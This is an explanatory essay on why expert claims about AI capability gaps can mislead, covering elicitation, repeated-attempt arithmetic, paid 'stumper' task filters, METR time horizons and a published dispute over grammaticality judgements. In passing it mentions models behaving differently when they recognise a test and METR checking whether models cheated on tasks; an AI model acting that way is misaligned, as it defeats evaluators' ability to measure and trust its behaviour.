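# Disputed claims about what AI models cannot do, and how expert judgements of capability gaps can mislead

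## What it means to say that a model cannot do a task

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers use them to build products that answer questions, write software and carry out long pieces of office work. Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by examining its internal workings, so developers and outside researchers give it tasks and count how many it gets right. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Domain experts write the tasks that need professional or research knowledge, and developers pay some of these experts to look for tasks that the newest models get wrong.

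These experts are looking for capability gaps, which are tasks or kinds of task that competent people can do and a given model cannot. A wrong answer is a reason to suspect a gap. Much of the disagreement about what AI can do comes from people who treat wrong answers as proof of a gap, and some comes from people who dismiss them.

### Three claims of different size

Suppose a linguist asks a model for the grammatical case of each noun in a Georgian sentence, and the model gets one wrong. The linguist could report that the model mislabelled that noun on that occasion, that the model cannot identify Georgian cases, or that AI cannot identify them.

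The report about one noun needs only a record of what happened. The claim about Georgian cases covers a kind of task, so one sentence is very weak evidence for it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and defines a capability as a consistent pattern over many test items that share the same conditions. For Georgian, one such group might be sentences where a past-tense verb puts its subject in a special grammatical case. A model that fails throughout that group but labels everything else correctly has a real but narrow gap, which neither a single sentence nor an overall score would reveal.

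"AI cannot do it" is larger again. It covers every model, including those that developers have not released, and whatever software anyone might put around them. It also has a date, which people tend to leave off. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, printed a list of things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. One entry was solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. AI systems have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the entry was out of date within months. (The report did describe itself as a static snapshot of a fast-moving field.)

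### Why a failure proves less than a success

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply philosophers' long-standing work on the word "can" to language models. They start from a definition they think most practitioners already use, which is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, how the software picks each next word, and any tools.

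This definition makes it harder to show that a model cannot do a task than that it can. A model can do a task if there is one set of conditions under which it succeeds, so showing that it cannot would require testing every set, which no tester can do. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery does not lose that ability when the light is poor. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, because performance depends so heavily on the particular examples and prompt.

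Successes can also mislead, though in fewer ways. The main one is contamination, where the model had access to the test answers through its training data or a web search. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to study causal reasoning. A model can also guess, or take a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. Harding and Sharadin therefore add to the definition the condition that the best explanation of the model's output must be that it was directed at the task. One way to test this is to change the question. If a model correctly adds 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded. A model that answered 57 because the prompt told it to answer 57 to everything will fail this test.

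Once a tester has ruled out leaks, shortcuts and luck, a correct answer is strong evidence of ability. A valid proof of an open problem is about the clearest example, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked. But one success only refutes the claim that the model can never do the task. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed again, or on how many similar problems.

The asymmetry does not justify dismissing every reported failure as the result of a badly run test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, notes that weak tests create uncertainty, but that uncertainty does not prove a hidden ability. Someone who thinks that a model could have done the task should run it better and show the result.

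### What can lie behind a wrong answer

Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, including choosing the prompt and input format, setting the reasoning time, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts, and training the model further. Several of the eight possible causes of the wrong Georgian label are forms of poor elicitation.

- The task or its answer key is faulty. Georgian grammarians traditionally call the ergative case the "narrative" case, and a key that accepts only one of the two names will mark a right answer wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts human error in labelling the correct answers among the reasons why benchmark scores mislead.
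- Information is missing. The right label may depend on a sentence that the linguist did not include, or on an earlier step that went wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes measuring a model on a task as it stands and again with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied. If the score jumps, much of the trouble lay in those steps.
- The format gets in the way. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which a different chunking significantly improved scores on a set of abstract puzzles. Formatting matters on the way out as well: GPT-4 once seemed to have got worse at programming because the scoring rule could not cope with a superficial change in how it laid out its code.
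- The model had too little time to reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* shows one model's scores in competition mathematics and PhD-level science rising substantially as it spent more computing power on each answer.
- The model had no tools. The software that gives a model tools, runs it and extracts its answer is the harness (many papers call it scaffolding). A linguist with a reference grammar open on the desk has an advantage over a model whose harness offers no search.
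- The attempt was unlucky. Most systems pick words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.
- The model was unwilling. It may refuse, or do half the work and suggest that the user finish it. Nobody expects a refusal over Georgian nouns, but tests that touch on weapons or poisons can set one off. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a threat to the validity of results.
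- The model lacks the ability.

Only the last of these eight cases is a capability gap, but the other seven can be mislabelled as one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim that does not specify how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when someone runs it well, and it can be large. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 result from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some multi-step tasks than changing the model version.

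*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which a tester can bring out by prompting or by adjusting the model's internal signals, from absent ones, which need further training. It is also unclear how much help a model can receive and still count as the same model. Harding and Sharadin think the answer is largely a matter of convention. They treat the prompt and the ordinary harness as conditions of the test, but when the harness becomes very elaborate, chaining many model calls together, they would count the whole system as a new model. Two people can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether "the model" did the task, because one means the bare model and the other means the model in its harness.

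### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Luck is the one cause on the list that a tester can quantify without special knowledge. Suppose a model solves an item on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.70, five in a row with probability 0.7⁵ (about 0.17), and ten in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.03). So if two linguists test the same model on this item, one who tries once will usually report a failure, while one who tries five times will see at least one success about 83% of the time.

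Repeated attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing produces at least one correct answer in ten tries about 94% of the time. A success among many attempts is good evidence of ability only when the answer is hard to guess by chance.

An average benchmark score of 30% could mean that a model solves every item on 30% of attempts, or that it always solves 30% of the items and never solves the rest. With five attempts per item, the first kind of model would solve about 83% of the items at least once, while the second would stay at 30%. Only the second result suggests that some items may be beyond the model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes this distinction in its definitions by giving each question its own probability of success and setting two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, which is tiny,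 the model effectively never solves the question, and above the higher one it solves it reliably. Between the two, the model solves the question only some of the time, so neither "can" nor "cannot" is an accurate description.

A capability gap is a comparison with competent people, so it needs a human baseline, which is the score of people who do the same task under the same conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. Such details affect results. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and bases that length on the average time of the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also counted the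 failed human attempts, which raised the models' measured task lengths by 28 to 47% but barely changed how fast those lengths double.

### Underclaiming

Researchers worried about exaggerated successes long before many of them worried about exaggerated failures. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, gave an early warning about exaggerated failures in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that language researchers had overreacted to hype and were publishing claims that made the best systems look much weaker than they were.

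Some of Bowman's examples concern old results that writers presented as current. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small additions to a reading-comprehension test could fool the leading systems without fooling people. The best system they studied scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two altered versions of the test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, roughly halving the errors. Papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning. Bowman also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, reached 96%.

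Some tests consist only of items that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. Bowman pointed out that the same method works on people. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgement, so a careful human would score zero on a test made up only of those disagreements.

He also doubted that understating what AI can do was a safe way to err. If critics stress what the systems cannot do in order to discourage harmful uses, a company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust them afterwards, even when they correctly say that the system is biased. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He proposed no matching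 rule for successes because, he argued, developers work to carry successes over from one generation of models to the next but don't do the same for failures.

All the models in Bowman's paper are long superseded, and its scores are of historical interest only. The argument never depended on them.

### Two opposite claims

The older complaint is that models cannot do X. A newer, opposite claim is that experts have run out of X tasks that models fail. Read literally, both are sweeping negatives, so one good counterexample disproves either. People who make the newer claim usually mean something weaker, that they no longer find failures in a reasonable amount of time, and that can be true while many failures remain.

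*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple economic model of how this happens. A test item can distinguish between strong models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best of them can do, because they all pass much easier items and all fail much harder ones. Useful items therefore have to get harder as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply because few people can do it. This assumption seems plausible, though they do not measure the cost curve. If it holds, experts can reach a point where they cannot afford to find new failures, even though many remain.

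Developers have reason to claim both that a model can do some tasks and that it cannot do others. A report that experts can no longer stump a model helps to sell it, and a finding that it cannot help anyone build a weapon makes it easier to release. Data companies that recruit experts and sell their work do best if models still have gaps that only scarce, expensive people can find. Esposito and Zhang take their evidence of that scarcity from the records of one such company, micro1. Professionals who would lose fees if models could do their work have an interest in saying that models cannot. Critics who object to present uses of AI may also lean towards saying this, while those who fear where AI is heading may lean towards saying that models can.

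Both claims can also be true at once, in different parts of one field. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at tasks whose results a computer can check. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert who can no longer find failures may have exhausted only those that are quick to check.

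## The linguist who found fewer tasks that OpenAI's models fail

Stephanie Palazzolo interviewed an unnamed linguist for The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025). In 2024, when he was helping to train OpenAI's o3 model, he could come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model couldn't do. With GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2025, he managed one or two a week. His experience is a much-simplified example of the claim that experts are running out of tasks that models fail, and it concerns only one person.

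The fall was somewhere between a third (from three to two) and three quarters (from four to one), and he was still finding failures when Palazzolo spoke to him. The headline goes further than her evidence. She reported that stumping the models had become a lot harder in certain fields, not that the tasks had run out.

### Has anyone said that the tasks have run out?

Josh Dzieza spoke with more than 30 people who produce training data for AI for a 2026 feature in The Verge, which Longreads excerpted. One of them, a man with a master's degree in linguistics, had found steady work for a year, but late in 2025 he noticed that the models were getting harder to stump. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model would find the right papers. He had been submitting three or four tasks a week and was now lucky to get one. Everyone else on the project saw the same decline,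 and then the project ended. In Dzieza's telling, the project had extracted what these people knew, and he expects other experts to "run out of skills to sell" sooner or later.

That is a stronger claim than Palazzolo's, but it may not be independent evidence. Both linguists are anonymous, both started at three or four tasks a week, and both noticed the change in the second half of 2025. They could be the same man, or two people on the same project. The end of the project is also weak evidence, because Dzieza himself describes AI developers stopping projects when they have enough data, want a different kind, or have found another supplier. And "lucky to get one" suggests that the linguist still found some tasks the models failed.

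No linguist appears to have claimed publicly, under their own name, that the field has no tasks left that models fail. The closest replies are about jobs. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, thinks superintelligent AI is a decade or more away and expects models to keep needing human input, which Mercor sells by recruiting experts for AI developers. According to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, experts who do this work don't think they are training themselves out of a job. Palazzolo's linguist felt that he was. People can disagree about this and still agree on how many hard linguistics questions are left.

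### How experts find failures for pay

Mercor is one of the biggest companies that hire professionals, usually as contractors, to train AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives its value as $10 billion, less than three years after its founding. Its rivals include Surge AI and Turing. According to Fortune (2026), applicants to Mercor fill in a form and then talk to an AI interviewer, which tailors its questions to their field, and Mercor's staff review the result. The company told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more.

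Mercor's *Expert Prompt Curators for Advanced AI Evaluation Dataset*, a job notice for specialists in fields from law to cultural studies, describes a fairly standard order for the work. The expert drafts an original, self-contained question with one clear answer, then runs it on advanced AI models, records where they fail and succeed, and writes a solution with the reasoning steps. Reviewers check the question and may send it back for changes. When a task has no single right answer, as with a business plan or an advertisement, experts instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a longer answer.

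Developers often want only tasks that their models cannot yet do, so many projects add a failure filter, which keeps a task only if one or more chosen models got it wrong. Contractors call the tasks it keeps "stumpers". Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who tried to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards and said that stumping them sounds easy but is really hard.

Pay varies widely. Mercor offers $50 to $70 an hour in its notice for prompt curators, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more. But harder work can also pay less. A copywriter interviewed by Dzieza moved from a project where she wrote rubrics to a nearly identical one where she also had to stump the model. She had the same amount of time per task and earned $8 an hour less.

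Secrecy makes this hard to study. Projects have code names, managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and contractors sign agreements that forbid them to describe their work in detail. Outsiders can't see the linguist's tasks, check his answers or run the questions on another model.

### What the pay rewards

*IMO Experts*, a Mercor notice for people who write problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, offers payment for each problem that a contributor completes and Mercor accepts, with no weekly cap. Contributors therefore earn most by finding whatever model failure is quickest to produce and will still get past a reviewer. That could be a deep problem, but it could also be an awkward wording, an obscure fact, or even a question whose official answer is wrong. Wrong official answers became a serious issue in Humanity's Last Exam, a large test built from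 questions that models failed.

Mercor tries to counter this by adjusting payment for the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the solution, and by asking for problems of high mathematical precision. It is impossible to tell from a job notice how well the reviewing works.

Time pressure has the same effect. The retail expert's managers cut her target time from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She began pasting her prompts into chatbots and asking how to reword them so that the chatbots couldn't answer. A prompt reworded this way may count as a stumper, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do for someone who asks for an inventory dashboard in ordinary words.

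Some projects restrict the model as part of the task. Mercor asks prompt curators for questions that existing systems cannot solve without searching or browsing the internet. This is a sensible way to test search, but a failure under that rule shows only that a model without search got the question wrong.

### What a three-model filter lets through

Mercor's *Circuit Design Writer* job ad is unusually explicit about selecting problems that AI models fail. Mercor wants electrical engineers with a PhD and at least five years in industry to write original problems, with full solutions, for a benchmark of the hardest questions in the field. They must run each problem on three frontier models "until at least one fails". The job pays $85 an hour.

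If each of the three models answers a certain problem correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three get it right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. At least one fails the other 49% of the time, so nearly half of such problems would pass the filter even though each model can usually solve them. In 79% of the cases where a problem passes, two of the three models solved it.

If "until" means that the engineer may keep trying, the chance of at least one failure rises to 74% with a second round on the same three models and to 87% with a third. Mercor may instead mean that the engineer should make the problem harder until a model fails. That would be a better procedure, though the final failure could still be a fluke.

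Even very easy questions sometimes get through Mercor's filter. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single attempt, and each solved at least one question in every family. But on average they got all four variants right only 86% of the time. If three models were each right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, about 9% of such questions would still get through the filter.

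The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that all three models always solve the same 80% of problems and never solve the rest. The filter then keeps only that remaining 20%, and each of those problems is either a real gap or faulty. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. For example, the evaluation organisation METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

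So the questions that pass the filter include some that the model consistently fails and some that it failed by chance. Running each question several more times would do much to separate the two. METR runs every task six times independently, then checks whether the model cheated or ran out of its computing budget. Mercor does not ask the circuit designers to do anything similar.

### What the weekly count measures

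A contractor's weekly count is the number of tasks they draft, times the share the model fails, times the share of those failures that reviewers accept. Neither journalist reported these numbers for the linguists, so the ones here are invented but plausible. If a linguist drafts ten tasks a week, the model fails half of them, and reviewers accept 70% of the failures, the count is 10 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.5 tasks. That is the middle of the range that Palazzolo's linguist gave for o3. The middle of his range for GPT-5 is 1.5, which several combinations of the three numbers could produce.

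| What changed | Drafts per week | Share the model fails | Share reviewers accept | Tasks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| The model improved | 10 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Reviewers became stricter | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| The expert wrote fewer drafts | 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| All three fell by about a quarter | 7.5 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

Only a fall in the share of tasks that the model fails would be direct evidence about the model. The linguist attributed the lower count to the model, and his explanation deserves some weight because he was there. But a contractor can easily miss that review is gradually getting stricter, and nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed reported that demands rose and time limits shrank as their projects went on. Both changes would lower the count even if the model stayed the same.

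Chance is a less likely explanation. If the count varied randomly around an average of 3.5, the linguist would find two tasks or fewer in about one week in three. But he was describing his usual weeks, and a month or two of such weeks in a row would be very unlikely.

Even if the whole decline came from the model, the same weekly counts could reflect a large improvement or a fairly modest one, depending on the linguist's filter. If he needed a single model to fail, a drop in the failed share from 0.50 to 0.21 means that the model went from solving half his drafts to solving 79% of them. If he needed any one of three models to fail, each model would have gone from solving about 79% to about 92%.

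The count also depends on where the expert looks. He would have used his best ideas early, while he was testing o3. OpenAI wanted his tasks in order to improve its models, so it had probably trained the next model on similar questions. A linguist with a different specialism, or one who had never written for OpenAI, might have found more failures in the same week. His count measures one person's search under one set of rules, so it can fall sharply even if models still fail many linguistics tasks.

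### Evidence of progress, but in a narrow format

The decline is still some evidence that models improved at the questions linguists were asking. Without any improvement, it would be surprising for the same expert to struggle more with the newer model and for a whole project to slow down together. A contributor to Humanity's Last Exam describes something similar in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*. He was used to free chatbots, and he found the frontier models that the organisers used harder to stump than he expected. He advises anyone who thinks that AI cannot answer a question to try a newer model. Direct tests of models on linguistic problems also show large gains.

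It is less clear exactly what improved. Dzieza's linguist complained that the model would find the correct papers, which sounds like better search as well as better linguistics. A model that looks up a description of an Indigenous language can answer a question about its verbs without being any better at working out the grammar of an undescribed language. This distinction makes no difference to most users, but it matters a lot for claims about what models understand of language.

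The format also excludes many kinds of work. A contractor's task has to be short enough to write in a few hours, and someone else has to be able to grade it. Few projects could accept a task such as spending six months with the last speakers of a language to write its grammar, or deciding which of two rival theories of syntax is more promising. Models may do such work badly even if they can answer every short question.

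Some evidence suggests that progress has been uneven in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such problems by letting it attempt them repeatedly and rewarding the correct attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

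People are also still finding short questions that models fail, at least outside linguistics. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind released its exam of simple questions in November 2026 and offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find more tasks that frontier models fail. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on the exam involved visual perception. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several companies get it wrong. A linguist who works only with text would never come across that failure.

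### How METR found harder tasks

Like the linguist, METR has had trouble finding tasks that AI models fail. For each model, METR reports a time horizon, which is the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. It finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks, mostly in software, get longer. The method works only if the model fails some of the tasks.

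Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models were catching up with the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger collection of tasks and new software for running the models. These changes raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, which suggests how much measured ability can depend on which tasks a tester chooses and how the tester runs them.

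In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the larger collection was already nearly saturated too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its score depends on a handful of long ones, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of those. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

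At that point, METR was running out of software tasks in its own collection that models fail. In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But a rising time horizon does not mean that there are few failures left to find, because the horizon is defined as the task length at which a model fails about half the time.

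A lone contractor cannot easily switch to longer tasks in the same way, because someone with a target time of half a working day cannot write, solve and test a task that takes a professional several days. If other fields resemble software, lengthening tasks within the range of two to thirty minutes may not produce many more that models fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty, but climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 30 minutes to five hours raises the difficulty for a model much more than going from three minutes to 30, although both multiply the length by ten.

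Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. METR reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks in its earlier research, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Yet models improved even at designing new AI evaluations, where METR's staff had found none of their work useful. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

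## Whether models can judge and analyse sentences

Outsiders cannot check the tasks that the two anonymous linguists wrote, but other linguists have published their tests of language models, including the sentences and the replies, and have argued in print about what the failures mean. In 2023 and 2024, PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published one such argument about whether models can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, which most speakers of a language can do without training.

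### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested the claim that language models could serve as theories of human language. They reasoned that anyone who has learned a rule of grammar should always accept sentences that follow it and reject sentences that break it. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, repeating every question ten times with each model. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were grammatical. They tested davinci2 in November 2022, davinci3 in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023.

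The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They answered yes 75% of the time, which implies that they accepted about four in five of the grammatical sentences and two in three of the ungrammatical ones. davinci3 was the most extreme, answering yes 89% of the time, so it looked almost perfect on the grammatical sentences and very poor on the rest. None of the three models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

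The models also answered inconsistently, giving their less common answer to a typical sentence nearly two times in ten. Dentella and colleagues checked whether this random variation had lowered the scores of models that usually answered correctly. They kept only the answer that each model gave more often to each sentence. The share of yes answers rose to 85%, and accuracy on the ungrammatical sentences fell, so random variation did not explain the low scores.

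For comparison, 80 native English speakers judged the same sentences. Each saw the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times. People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences, but people did far better on the ungrammatical ones. People's answers also became more accurate and more stable with repetition, while the models' did not.

Dentella and colleagues drew a conclusion that went well beyond three models. They took from Noam Chomsky the idea that a sentence can be grammatical however improbable it is. Since AI models work from probabilities, they argued, these models are "unable to master the distinction in question". That is a claim about all such systems, based on three models from one company. (In their closing sentence they are more careful and limit themselves to the tested models at their current stage of development.)

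### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests both whether a model has picked up the rule and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. Plenty of people speak a language well without being able to state its rules. Hu and colleagues therefore looked instead at the probabilities that the models assign to sentences.

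A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, to every possible next token.) Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The result is tiny, so researchers usually take its negative logarithm, which they call surprisal. This turns the product into a sum:

surprisal of a sentence = −log₂ P(first word) − log₂ P(second word, given the first) − …

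The less probable a sentence is, the higher its surprisal, and each extra bit means that it is half as probable.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature tested, one grammatical and one not. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Suppose, for illustration, that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 1 in 20 and "have" a probability of 1 in 1,000. The surprisal is then 4.3 bits for "has" and 10.0 bits for "have". The first two words add the same surprisal to both sentences, so if "studied" is equally likely after either verb, the ungrammatical sentence is 5.6 bits more surprising, or 50 times less probable. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower total surprisal.

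Hu and colleagues wrote a matching partner for each original sentence. On these pairs, the davinci models, which had done badly when asked to judge sentences, had perfect or near-perfect scores on seven of the eight phenomena.

The exception was centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, as in "the cat the dog bit died". With two layers, it becomes hard to notice a missing verb, as in "The letter that the clerk who the bank hired was lost", which has no verb for what the clerk did with the letter. The human participants were right about only 47% of the centre-embedding sentences, slightly worse than guessing. Since people fail on them too, the models' failures on these sentences are poor evidence of a capability gap.

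The less surprising a sentence was to the model relative to its partner in the pair, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models for judgements again, because they had noticed that people and models had done different tasks. People had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had replied freely and Dentella and colleagues had coded the replies. When Hu and colleagues gave models the exact prompt that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants on the original answer key. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before Dentella and colleagues published their paper, so the paper's general claim was already out of date when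 it appeared.

### The rejoinder

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argued that their critics had changed the test. Fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from the original study. More importantly, a speaker can reject "Every child have studied" without being shown the correct version, and the new test no longer required the models to do this. Nobody had tested people on the pairs either, so when Hu and colleagues called the models' abilities human-like, they were comparing a model's preference between two sentences with a person's verdict on one. This complaint seems fair to me. Choosing between two sentences is usually easier than judging one, because it doesn't require deciding how odd a sentence must be before it counts as wrong.

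Their second objection used the surprisal figures themselves. If low probability marks a sentence as ungrammatical, ungrammatical sentences should have surprisal above some threshold and grammatical ones below it. The best threshold Leivada and colleagues found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost exactly what the models had scored when asked.

Leivada and colleagues also found odd replies among those Hu and colleagues had counted as correct. One was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", a stray sentence followed by the right letter. It is hard to imagine a person answering like that. They quote only this reply and give no count, so it is unclear how much a stricter rule would lower the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

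The threshold result is weaker evidence against models' grasp of grammar than it first appears. Every extra word adds surprisal, and rare words add more. A long grammatical sentence about a lawnmower startling a child will therefore have a much higher total than "Every child have studied", even in a model that has learned every rule of English. Researchers use minimal pairs to cancel out these differences in length and vocabulary. The threshold result does show that raw probability is a bad measure of grammaticality, which was part of the original argument.

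### What each measure tests

The two sides hardly disagree about the numbers for the davinci models. They disagree about which measure reveals knowledge of grammar.

| Measure | What the model has to do | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open yes-or-no question | Apply the rule, understand the question and report a verdict | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Same question, answered C or N | The same, with only two permitted replies | Near chance | Near chance |
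| Minimal pairs | Give the grammatical version the higher probability | Near ceiling, except centre embedding | Near ceiling, except centre embedding |
| Single surprisal threshold | Give grammatical sentences higher probabilities whatever their length and vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Proofreading an essay requires doing well on the first measure, and davinci3 didn't. The minimal pairs are better evidence of whether a model can learn English grammar from text alone. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews a growing body of evidence that models do learn how phrases nest inside one another, which fits the minimal-pair result.

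All of these scores also depend on a disputed answer key. The key marks "themselves" as ungrammatical when it refers to one person. Some participants agreed, but others accepted every sentence of this type. Hu and colleagues think the second group speaks a variety of English in which singular "themselves" is grammatical. The key also marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted it. Dentella and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with a sentence they had marked as grammatical, where sticklers would want "whom".

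This affects good results as well as bad ones. When GPT-4 outscored people, part of its advantage may have been that it agreed with the linguists who wrote the answer key where ordinary speakers disagreed with them.

### When the question is harder than the grammar

Before the PNAS exchange ended, Hu and Levy had compared asking a model about language with reading its probabilities directly. For example, a researcher can measure the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model handled the question perfectly, the two methods would give the same probabilities.

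Hu and Levy tested six models both by reading the probabilities the models gave to words and by asking them questions, and the two methods often disagreed. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave scores at least as good as asking, and the methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the rule.

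Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the term "auxiliary task demands" from child psychology to describe the parts of a task that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can talk, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Reducing these demands is different from making the underlying problem easier. Using smaller numbers makes sums easier, whereas taking the sums out of a story removes a demand that has little to do with arithmetic.

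Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They measured each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities it gave them. Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the difference was generally smaller in larger models. It also shrank during training in the one model they followed.

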